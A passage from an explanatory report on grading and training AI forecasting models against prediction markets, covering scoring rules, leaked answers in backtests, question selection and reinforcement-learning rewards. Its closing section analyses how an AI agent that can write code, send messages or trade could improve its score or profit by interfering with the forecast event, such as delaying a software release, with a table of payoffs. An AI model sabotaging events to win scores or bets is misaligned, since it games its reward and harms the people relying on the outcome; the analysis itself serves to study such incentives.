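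Alur and colleagues found a larger gain in busy markets. They made 1,610 forecasts on 322 markets and looked for the weighted average of forecast and market price that best fitted the outcomes. Their system's forecasts got a weight of 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47). The system alone had a Brier score of 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the price and 0.106 for the weighted average.

By the formulas above, these scores imply that the system typically disagreed with the price by about 21 points and that a third of this disagreement was justified. Betting in proportion to the disagreement would therefore have made money before costs, despite the system's worse score. However, five forecasts about the same market are not independent tests, and Bridgewater tested its own system on past events.

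*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also reports that a cautious blend beat the market price. It covers markets on what people will say on earnings calls, a type of contract that Gu and colleagues avoided in their live trial.

The same test can show that a market price adds nothing. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) combines market prices with FluSight, an ensemble of flu forecasts, and finds that the best blend gives the market zero weight under both the Brier and the log score. Beating the market's score is therefore less impressive in some subjects than in others.

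### A finding of almost no added information

Vaticinus Research reached the most pessimistic conclusion. It predicted outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and a model's forecast together, and measured how much the log score improved.

Adding a second predictor always improves the fit to existing data, even if the predictor is random. With N questions, a useless forecast appears to add about 1/(2N), which is 0.01 for 50 questions and 0.002 for 250. After subtracting this amount, Vaticinus found that models added an average of 0.0012 to the log score across 370,972 forecasts in 25 ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.0046 before the correction. The gain did not rise between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters added 0.091 in the one round with human data.

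For a Kelly bettor, 0.0012 means growth of about 0.12% per bet before costs, the same as from an edge of 2.4 percentage points on every 50-cent contract. A buyer in a busy Kalshi market needs an edge of 2.75 points to cover costs, so "almost nothing" is a fair description for such a trader.

The preprint names no individual authors, and the group behind it builds forecasting systems. But its data and code are public, so others can check the result. Its term "liquid market price" does not fit all of its sources well, because they include Manifold, INFER and Metaculus as well as Polymarket.

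The comparison with people is weaker than the finding about models. It rests on 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. The price had a Brier score of 0.131 on those questions, nearly twice its 0.069 on the whole round, so there was more room than usual for improvement. The models still made no improvement, adding −0.003 on the same questions. The 95% interval for the gap between people and models runs from 0.004 to 0.177.

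Much of the difference from Bridgewater's result probably comes from the systems each study tested. Vaticinus mainly examined ForecastBench's standard set of models with fairly simple prompts. Bridgewater used ten agents that searched the news and a supervisor that then investigated their disagreements. Tiwari and colleagues, whose models could not search, also found almost no gain on Polymarket. In the Vaticinus data, research systems submitted by outside teams added more than the standard models, 0.0040 on average, but the effect nearly vanishes without their best round. Five entries in Gu and colleagues' archive beat the market, which is further evidence that some systems now add information to real-money prices.

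### The choice of questions

Brier scores give more weight to questions near 50%, where there is more uncertainty to remove. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test of 50 events with a 50% chance each and 50 rare events with a 5% chance each. One forecaster predicts perfectly which rare events will happen but knows only the base rate for the others, so its average score is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% events. Its average is about 0.10, which is lower and therefore better.

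If the rare events are disasters, the forecaster with the worse score may be far more useful. The gap nearly disappears under the log score. If the second forecaster gets its 0.15 by correctly sorting the even events into 82% and 18% chances, the average log scores are −0.347 and −0.338.

Subtracting the score of a price that reflects only the base rates (how often each kind of event happens) doesn't change the forecasters' ranking. Their market-relative Brier scores are about +0.024 and +0.050.

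Comparing a model's score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate is a useful check on whether the model has any information about individual questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without search results or prices. On questions that settled from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The constant forecast scored 0.216, so their advantage was only 0.024 to 0.033. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast. The comparison is slightly harsh on the models, because nobody knows a test's exact base rate in advance.

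The subject of the questions affected the score more than the choice of Claude model did. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, although the geopolitics set had only 34 questions. The largest difference between the Claude models that Li and colleagues compared directly was 0.009. A developer could report a much better score by testing on different subjects.

Selecting questions by outcome can distort scores even more. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2026) started with 3,427 settled Polymarket questions, 83% of which resolved No. To stop models from scoring well by always predicting No, it used a subset of 216 with nearly equal numbers of Yes and No outcomes. A forecaster who gave every question a 17% chance of Yes would have had a Brier score of about 0.14 on the original questions and 0.35 on the balanced set.

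Scoring a model relative to market prices doesn't fix this. If every price had been a correct 17%, a model that said 50% to everything would have beaten the price by about 0.10 on the balanced set, with no information about any question. Correct prices match outcomes on average over all questions, but they need not match over a subset that someone picked after seeing the answers.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed events whose eventual outcome the market had already priced as nearly certain. In an extreme case, if 100 events traded at 98 cents and 98 of them happened, removing those 98 would leave only the two failures, on which the market price's Brier score would be 0.96. All 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo* still trailed the market, so the filter is unlikely to explain the market's lead.

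### Skipped questions and unreadable answers

A model that chooses its own questions can improve its average score by skipping the hard ones. In the test with even and rare events, a forecaster that always gives the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.149 on all 100 questions but 0.0475 if it answers only the rare ones. Its market-relative score is zero in both cases if the market prices also match the base rates.

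A model can raise its average score relative to the market by skipping questions, even if its forecasts are no better. Suppose it scores 0.02 better than the market price on each of ten questions and copies the price on the other 90. Its average advantage is 0.002 if it answers all 100 questions and 0.02 if it answers only the ten. An organiser can remove this difference by entering the market price as the model's forecast on every question it skips.

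Formatting can also change a score. *Forecast-Dojo* scores an unusable answer as if it gave every outcome equal probability. GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score, which adds up the errors on all outcomes and so can exceed 1, improved from 0.554 to 0.546 when the model could keep notes between forecasts. Its unusable answers also fell from 4.5% to 0.5%. On questions where it gave usable answers both with and without notes, the notes did not improve its forecasts.

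A fixed formula can improve forecasts without adding information about individual events. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, so they multiplied the log odds of each forecast by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, this improved their system's Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. The correction benefits people who use the probabilities, but a fair comparison should apply it to the human forecasts too. Alur and colleagues did this and still found their system slightly ahead.

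Calibration is easier to improve, because a model can look better calibrated just by predicting the base rate, like the forecaster in the papal conclave example who gave every cardinal a 1% chance.

### Wrong settlements and capped scores

Suppose officials settle a share η of questions wrongly, whatever the true answer. An event with true probability q then enters the record as having happened with probability

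r = q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η.

Scores are computed from the recorded outcome, so a forecaster gets the best expected Brier or log score by reporting the probability that an event will be recorded as having happened, rather than the probability that it will happen. If 2% of settlements are wrong and an event has a 99.9% chance of happening, the best report is 97.9%. Reporting 99.9% instead worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004 but the expected log score by 0.044.

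Paleka and colleagues analyse a simpler hedge, in which the forecaster never goes below t or above 1 − t. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best limit under the log score is

t = 2η/(1 + 2η).

If 2% of questions are settled wrongly, the forecaster should keep its forecasts between 3.8% and 96.2%. This improves its average log score by only 0.0008, because few questions in this example are close to certain. The gain would be larger in a test with many such questions. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool settles the questions.

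Organisers can instead build a cap into the score, for example by treating every forecast above 99% as 99% and every forecast below 1% as 1%. The rule is still proper, since honesty never lowers the expected score. But it is no longer strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 99.9% gets the same score for saying 99%, 99.9% or 100%. The cap prevents infinite losses, but it also gives forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 the same score.

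Limiting only the loss makes the log score improper. Suppose no forecast can score below ln 0.01 = −4.61, but correct forecasts above 99% still earn their full score. If a forecaster believes an event is 98% likely, reporting 98% gives an expected score of −0.098. Reporting 100% gives 0.02 × −4.61 = −0.092, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

Wrong settlements still distort a log score measured relative to the market price. Contracts pay according to the official settlement, so a price of 98 cents may allow for the chance of a mistaken settlement. A model that forecasts 99.9% scores 0.019 better than the price when the settlement is right and 3.0 worse when it is wrong, so one wrong settlement cancels the gains from 156 right ones.

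### Leaked answers in tests on past events

When researchers test a model on past events, it may find the answers. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for material on 393 settled Metaculus questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

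Some of these pages had changed since publication. For a question that opened in 2021, the search returned a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Other old articles had sidebars with recent headlines. Paleka and colleagues add that a search engine may rank old pages by what became important later. When they searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

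El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page that gave away the answer. With clean pages, the model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242, almost the same as with no pages. With only pages that contained major leaks or the answer itself, it scored 0.108. The same model had judged which pages leaked, so it may have made the same mistakes in both roles.

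Leaks are not always this common. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained later information. Removing every result their AI checker flagged raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, the checker missed 9 of 25 leaks in a sample they reviewed by hand.

The fact that a question has settled can reveal its answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which she would have reached in 2026. If the question is known to have settled by 2025, a model can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found shortcuts of this kind in at least 3.8% of one dataset and 10% of another.

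Models can also score better by remembering outcomes from training. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that partial memory is enough to distort a score. In their model of leakage, memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, which multiplies its Brier score by (1 − w)². Moving a forecast halfway therefore lowers its Brier score by 75%, and lower scores are better.

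Suppose a model would copy a correct market price of 60%, except that it has partly memorized the outcomes. It forecasts 80% for events that happened and 30% for events that did not. Its expected Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.06, and its market-relative score rises from zero to +0.18, more than 20 times the best score in the archive of Gu and colleagues. In a simulation, buying 2(p − b) contracts would earn an average of 24 cents per question. Comparing the model with the price cannot remove the effect of the leak, because traders did not know the outcomes when they set the price.

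In Zhang and Stadie's model, leaks help most when the outcome surprised the crowd. Those are also the events on which bets pay best.

A common check for memorised answers compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061, even though the scores were measured relative to the crowd's. Models know more about the months near their cutoff, and the better scores that result can be mistaken for memorisation.

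Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't rule out leakage, because nobody knows how badly the model would have done on the same questions without it. The Claude models that Li and colleagues tested may therefore have benefited from leakage, even though they scored no better on older questions, whose answers they could have memorised.

One suggested test for leakage is to look for a sudden change at the training cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop abruptly. Another is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events. These tests revealed one sign of leakage at a cutoff, but no significant leakage in five models with suspicious before-and-after gaps.

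A frozen archive guards against leaks through search. *HINDCAST* let models read only Reddit posts written before a set date, and search still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. But *HINDCAST* included only markets on which the archive strongly supported the actual outcome, which favours models that search. On entertainment questions, search did more harm than good. Most of these questions were about whether a song would reach number one, and nearly all resolved to No. Models usually predicted No without search, but with it they treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence for Yes.

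Live questions rule out leaks from both search and training. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on open markets without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111. With so few markets, that difference can't be distinguished from chance.

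## What does a model learn when each grade is its training reward?

Developers can also use these grades to train forecasters, usually through reinforcement learning. The model tries several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-graded ones more likely. Settled questions suit this method because the answers can be graded against the outcome, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning.

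Each training step starts with a question and the news available on some date before the question settled. The model answers several times, with enough randomness that its forecasts differ. A program scores each forecast against the outcome and subtracts the group's average score. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the reasoning and forecasts that scored above average become more likely and the others less likely. One widely used version of this method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

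Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.60, the model's four forecasts are 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows how far each forecast's reward is above or below the group's average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.115 | +0.185 | +0.005 |
| 0.60 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.015 |
| 0.70 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.005 |
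| 0.80 | +0.095 | −0.205 | −0.025 |

Training favours 0.80 if the event happens and 0.50 if it does not. It favours the correct forecast of 0.60 only on average, over many similar questions.

### The best forecast under each reward

Now suppose the reward is the profit from the proportional bet, which buys 2(p − b) contracts. Before trading costs,

expected profit = 2(p − b)(q − b).

On any one question, the price b and the true probability q are fixed, so the expected profit is a straight line in the forecast p and has no peak at q. If the event is likelier than the price implies, raising the forecast always raises the expected profit, so training pushes the forecast to 100%. Training pushes it to 0% if the event is less likely than the price implies. The market-relative Brier score equals this profit minus (p − b)², which penalizes overconfidence.

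The size of the mispricing affects only how fast training moves the forecast to an extreme. With a price of 50%, true probabilities of 51% and 99% both lead to a forecast of 100%. If the price is exactly right, every forecast earns zero on average. Chance outcomes can then push a forecast to an extreme, and the reward will not correct it.

The table shows the expected value of several rewards when the price is 50% and the true probability is 60%.

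| Reward | Forecast 60% | Forecast 80% | Forecast 100% | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, proportional bet | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Profit, one contract | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | anything above 50% |
| Kelly bettor's change in wealth | +4% | +12% | +20% | 100% |
| Kelly bettor's change in log wealth | +0.020 | −0.085 | minus infinity | 60% |
| Market-relative Brier score | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 60% |

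A model rewarded with the profit on one contract learns only which side of the price to take. If all the forecasts in a group fall on the same side, they earn the same amount and the model learns nothing from that question. Staking one dollar instead of buying one contract doesn't change which side is better, but it gives long shots far more influence on training.

If a Kelly bettor's reward is the change in its log wealth, that reward equals the market-relative log score, so the best forecast is the true probability. If the reward is the money itself, the best forecast is 100%, even though a bettor who stakes everything on an event with a 60% chance goes broke 40% of the time.

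As a training reward, a market-relative score (a proper score minus the market price's score) is equivalent to the plain proper score. The price's score is the same for every forecast in a group, so it cancels out when the program subtracts the group's average.

A model rewarded for coming first learns to gamble, as entrants do in contests with a single prize. If only the best of the four forecasts in the earlier example earned a reward, 0.80 would win whenever the event happened and 0.50 would win whenever it did not, so the honest forecast of 0.60 would never win.

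In a real market, buying pushes the price up, which restores some of the missing charge. Suppose the price b is 50%, the true probability is 60%, and a model that forecasts p buys 200(p − b) contracts. If the market offers two contracts at each cent, as in the Brier schedule described earlier, the most profitable forecast is the true 60%. If it offers four at each cent, the most profitable forecast is 70%, and if it offers one, 55%. The model's output is effectively an order size that depends on the market's liquidity.

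An honest probability is enough to work out any of these bets. But no one can recover the probability from the forecast of a model trained on proportional profit at a fixed price, because the model outputs 100% whether the true probability is 51% or 99%. All of these results assume that the forecast doesn't influence the event.

### How dividing by the spread distorts a proper score

After subtracting the group's average, standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so that rewards have a similar spread on every question. This division can undo the effect of a proper score.

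In the example with four forecasts, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.079 if the event happens and 0.146 if it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore multiplies the gains from a confident hit by about 13, but the penalties for a confident miss by only about 7.

| Forecast | Average without division | Average with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.005 | −0.37 |
| 0.60 | +0.015 | +0.02 |
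| 0.70 | +0.005 | +0.19 |
| 0.80 | −0.025 | +0.16 |

Training now favours 0.70, and it even prefers 0.80 to the correct 0.60.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that subtracting the average is harmless, because it shortens the expected update without changing its direction. If the program also divides by the spread, and the group is large, training pulls a yes-or-no forecast towards

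target = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀),

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the group's scores if the event happens and σ₀ is the standard deviation if it does not. The target is the true probability only if the two are equal. In the example, it is 73%.

The target also moves as the model changes. If a group's forecasts all lie close to p, then σ₁ and σ₀ are in the ratio (1 − p) to p for any smooth proper score. Writing each probability as odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, the formula becomes

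target odds = true odds × current odds.

If the true probability is 60% and the model correctly forecasts 60%, its target is 69%. Once it forecasts 69%, its target is 77%. The target keeps moving ahead of the forecast until the forecast reaches 100%, or 0% if the event is less likely than not. With this one step added, a model trained on a proper score learns little more than one trained on accuracy.

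Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with a known true probability, and rewarded a very simple model with the log score. With division, the model learned to forecast 99%, the highest value available, in every category with a true probability above 50%, and 1%, the lowest, in every category below 50%.

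With division, the model's forecasts differed from the actual frequencies by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points without it. The error was this large because the model gave the likelier side a 99% chance, while that side wins 75% of the time when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both versions picked the correct side on 75% of questions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

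The same thing happened when Bereket and Leskovec trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on real biology experiments. The model forecast whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. Its average calibration error was 29 points with division and about 4 points without it, while accuracy was almost the same.

Training on world events can cause the same drift. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions, using the Brier score as the reward. With division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without division, 7.9% were that extreme. These shares do not show how many of the extreme forecasts were justified, but some clearly were not. For example, the model described the chance that Donald Trump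 would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference as "almost zero", then forecast exactly 0.

Without the division, some answers still switched between English and Chinese or contained gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both problems and for missing explanations, and trained on about 100,000 questions, most of them machine-generated. Such answers became rarer, and 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges.

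Further evidence comes from AlphaBet, a system that Ye and colleagues built on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. AlphaBet searches an archive of dated news before making each forecast. They trained it with and without division, under both the Brier and the log score. The table gives the results after 39 training steps, on 3,188 forecasts. Many questions had several possible outcomes, so these Brier scores can go up to 2.

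| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Division made both scores worse under both rewards, but with the Brier reward, about half of the difference in Brier score comes from invalid answers, which received the worst possible score of 2. The log reward gives cleaner evidence, because both versions gave few invalid answers and the difference is just as large. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both versions, the differences in score remained significant, but the differences in accuracy did not.

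In these runs, division made the forecasts too extreme. With three or more outcomes, it can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

### Five proper scores, one model

Training with different proper scores can produce different forecasters even without division. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with five proper scores and kept the other settings the same. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions. The others are Ville Satopää, of the business school INSEAD, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters.

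The questions concerned news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and had forecast horizons of 7 to 90 days. The researchers used 7,076 for training and another 965 for testing. For each training question, the model received summaries of news from before the forecast date and gave eight forecasts. Each run lasted 200 steps.

Besides the Brier and log scores, the researchers used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). They also used two scores from a family that lets the designer choose which probabilities matter most. Beta(2,8) puts 80% of its weight on probabilities below 30%, and Beta(8,8) puts 90% of its weight between 30% and 70%.

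All five have the same best forecast, but they pull a wrong forecast towards it with different strength. The slope of the expected score is

w(p)(q − p),

where w(p) is the number of contracts at price p in the score's schedule of offers. The table shows w(p) as a multiple of its value at 50%.

| Reward | At 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
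| Beta(2,8) | 8.9 | 10.7 | 1 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00001 | 0.04 | 1 |

A model that forecasts 5% when the true probability is 10% gets a strong correction from the log score and practically none from Beta(8,8). This would not matter if the model could set every forecast separately and train forever, because even a weak correction would eventually lead it to the true probability. But a real model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that improves one forecast can worsen another, and training ends after a limited number of steps. The weight each reward gives to different probabilities therefore affects which errors remain. The five rewards also differ in scale, and the researchers did not tune the training settings separately for each one.

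The main results come from one training run per reward. Calibration error here is the average absolute gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. The ranking measure is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
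| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Training improved the Brier score under every reward. For the Brier reward, the 95% interval for the improvement is 0.012 to 0.031. Forecasting 28.5% for every test question, the share that settled Yes, would have scored 0.204, so even the untrained model had some useful information.

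The trained models differ much less, except for the one trained on the Beta(8,8) score. Its poor calibration fits the score's weighting, because most of the events did not happen and the score barely penalizes errors in low forecasts.

Developers won't necessarily get the best result on a score by training on it. In the table, the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and the log-trained model had the best log score, but the other three rewards don't fit this pattern. The Brier-trained model had a better spherical score than the model trained on that score, and the log-trained model had the best Beta(2,8) score. The model trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score of all five trained models.

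The ranking also depends on how the researchers counted the forecasts. The table pools five forecasts per question. With one forecast per question, the Beta(2,8) model had the best Brier score, log score and calibration error.

Repeating the training weakened the pattern further. Turtel and colleagues ran the Brier and log rewards three times each, with different random seeds.

| Reward | Brier scores of the three runs | Average Brier score | Average log score | Average calibration error |
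|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | −0.5126 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1635, 0.1669, 0.1682 | 0.1662 | −0.5242 | 0.066 |

The log-trained models now have the better average on both scores. But Brier scores differ more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards' averages, so the results do not show which reward gives better Brier scores. The log reward's advantage in calibration is more consistent, although its worst run was about as badly calibrated as a typical Brier-trained one. The ranking measure averaged 0.7395 for both rewards.

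The researchers found a clearer difference when they used a statistical model to split forecasting errors into bias, missing information and random noise. Across the three runs, the Brier-trained models used more information, while the log-trained models had less noise and less bias.

Averaging removes noise, so this difference should affect how much a model gains from combining several forecasts. In the main experiment, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026. It improved the untrained model's score by 0.0073, about a third of the improvement from training.

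Turtel and colleagues present their results as a comparison under one set of conditions and do not recommend one score for every purpose. They tested one base model on one set of questions, and they repeated runs for only two of the five rewards.

### Outcomes or market prices

Every reward discussed so far depends on how a question settled, and a single outcome is a very noisy guide to a probability. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, consider using the market price as a training target. A price of 60% is usually much closer to the true probability than an outcome of 0 or 1. But a model trained only on prices learns to reproduce them, so it has little chance of forecasting more accurately than they do.

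Their argument implies that the better training target, market prices or outcomes, depends on how many similar questions there are. Suppose a type of event happens 60% of the time and the market always overprices it by 5 percentage points. The event's observed frequency over n outcomes has a standard error of √(0.24/n), which falls to 5 points at n = 96. Prices are therefore the better guide until about 100 such questions have resolved, after which outcomes are better. Daily temperature contracts reach that number within months, but US presidential elections would take almost 400 years.

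Lee and colleagues also describe a compromise by Halawi and colleagues, who counted a forecast as correct if it fell within 15 points of the price on the side of the actual outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted. This rule would make a poor training reward, because a forecast equal to the price would count as correct whatever the outcome.

A later price may be a better target than either. Suppose a market now at 60% will move to 80% or 40% next month, with equal probability. If both later prices are right, their average is the true probability today, so a forecast of 60% still gets the best expected Brier score against the later price. This target has a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the outcome, so the model needs about a sixth as many questions to learn equally well. Training also doesn't have to wait for the questions to settle.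 But if the later price is wrong, the model learns the market's error.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between outcomes and market prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. Outcomes are authoritative, but they arrive late and don't show which search or reasoning step helped. Prices arrive far more often but include the effects of thin trading and herding.

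Developers can also get more training examples from each outcome by asking the same question on several dates. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet on 1,028 Polymarket events with about four forecast dates each. Its final Brier score was 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a version trained on one date per event. The gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed. Using several dates lets the model practise on the same event with different amounts of evidence, although it doesn't add independent outcomes.

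Training on the same questions repeatedly is riskier. Turtel and colleagues (2025) used each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting. Once a model has memorised an outcome, it earns the best reward on that question by forecasting 0 or 100%, even under a proper score. Lee and colleagues warn that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards these extremes, and that a model which reaches them is probably not searching and reasoning properly. They suggest stopping training early as one safeguard.

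### Do models trained on scores trade well?

Xu and colleagues list training methods for event forecasters, with rewards based on outcomes, correct answers or market prices. None of these forecasters learned from trading profit. The trading results below come from models that learned from the Brier score and then traded only in simulation.

The 14-billion-parameter model from 2025 is the main example. Turtel and colleagues tested it on 1,265 Polymarket questions, with all forecasts dated after the last training question had settled. For each question, a program bought one Yes contract if the model's forecast was above the last quoted price, or one No contract if it was below. It paid one cent above that price to allow for fees and slippage. The table includes two versions of the model, both trained without division.

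| Forecaster | Brier score | Simulated profit |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | – |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | $52 |
| Trained model, modified GRPO | 0.192 | $54 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | $39 |

Both trained versions had much worse Brier scores than the price, yet they made about 12 cents per dollar staked. To buy the right contract, a model only needs its forecast to be on the right side of the price, so better calibration helped only when it moved a forecast across the price.

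Luck probably doesn't explain the whole profit. Before the extra cent, the squared profit on one contract equals the squared error of the price, so the price's Brier score of 0.151 estimates the variance of the profit per contract. Over 1,265 independent questions, the standard deviation of the total profit is about √(1,265 × 0.151), or $14. Luck could more easily explain the $13 gap between the first trained version and o1. If the two took opposite sides on 200 questions, luck alone would often produce a gap of about $11.

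Every model in the test made money, including the original model before training, even when the program had to bet on every question. Training therefore cannot explain all of the profit. Out-of-date prices would have helped every model, as would any later news that the researchers' filter missed. The seven-forecast version earned almost all of its profit when the price was between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the price was far from 50%, that version did no better than chance.

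Training improved AlphaBet's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, which was still worse than the 0.498 that market prices scored on the same 230 events (Ye and colleagues, *Forecast-Dojo*). Its log score trailed the market's by 0.399 per forecast, compared with 0.726 before training. A Kelly bettor who divided all its money among the outcomes according to AlphaBet's forecasts would typically keep about 67% of it after each bet, compared with 48% before training. Smaller bets could still make money if AlphaBet's disagreement with the price is partly justified.

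To find out what AlphaBet had learned, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that it and the original model had found, and had each model forecast from both sets. Using the original model's articles, AlphaBet improved on that model's score from 0.702 to 0.642. Using its own articles, it scored 0.628. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from turning the same evidence into better probabilities, and one-fifth from finding better evidence. Better probabilities reduce a trader's losses from overconfidence, but AlphaBet would make money only if its forecasts also contained information that the price does not yet reflect.

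## What if the forecaster can influence the event?

A forecaster can also improve its grade by changing the event. The proof that honesty gives the best expected score assumes that the forecaster can't do this. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. The assumption may not hold for an AI agent that can write code, send messages or place trades.

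Suppose a software release has a 90% chance of going out on time, and the market price is also 90 cents. An honest forecaster says 90% and has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If it can control the timing, it can get a perfect score of 0 by making sure the release is on time and forecasting 100%, or by making sure it is late and forecasting 0%. The table compares these choices under several grades. The trader buys contracts on whichever outcome it brings about.

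| Grade | Leave the release alone | Guarantee it is on time | Make it late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Market-relative Brier score | 0 | +0.01 | +0.81 |
| Peer score, if everyone else says 90% | 0 | +10.5 | +230.3 |
| Profit on one contract | $0 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| Profit per dollar staked | $0 | $0.11 | $9.00 |

Under the Brier score, both kinds of interference improve the score equally, so the forecaster would choose the easier one. Ensuring the expected outcome is often easier, because it means removing only a 10% chance of delay. Partial influence also favors the expected outcome. An honest forecaster's expected score is q(1 − q), so raising the chance of an on-time release to 95% improves it to 0.0475, while lowering the chance to 85% worsens it to 0.1275. Lowering the chance helps only if it falls below 10%. Sabotage can still be easier than ensuring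 an on-time release, since one engineer may be able to delay a release that nobody could guarantee.

The other grades reward a forecaster most when the outcome is a surprise. As a training reward, a market-relative score is equivalent to a plain proper score only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome. Here the market price scores 0.01 if the release is on time and 0.81 if it is late, so a forecaster that controls the outcome also controls the score it has to beat. The same is true of the peer score if the other forecasters don't know that the forecaster plans to influence the outcome.

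Once a forecaster has committed to 90%, its Brier score will be 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to help the release along and none to delay it. Its market-relative score will be zero either way. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) use this kind of incentive in *Predicting Own Action*. They ask people to forecast their own behaviour, and a strictly proper score then gives those people a reason to act as they said they would.

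### A bigger position, a bigger motive

A trader can multiply the reward for interfering by buying more contracts. If a contract pays $1 when a release is late, someone who buys 10,000 of them at 10 cents each makes $9,000 by delaying the release.

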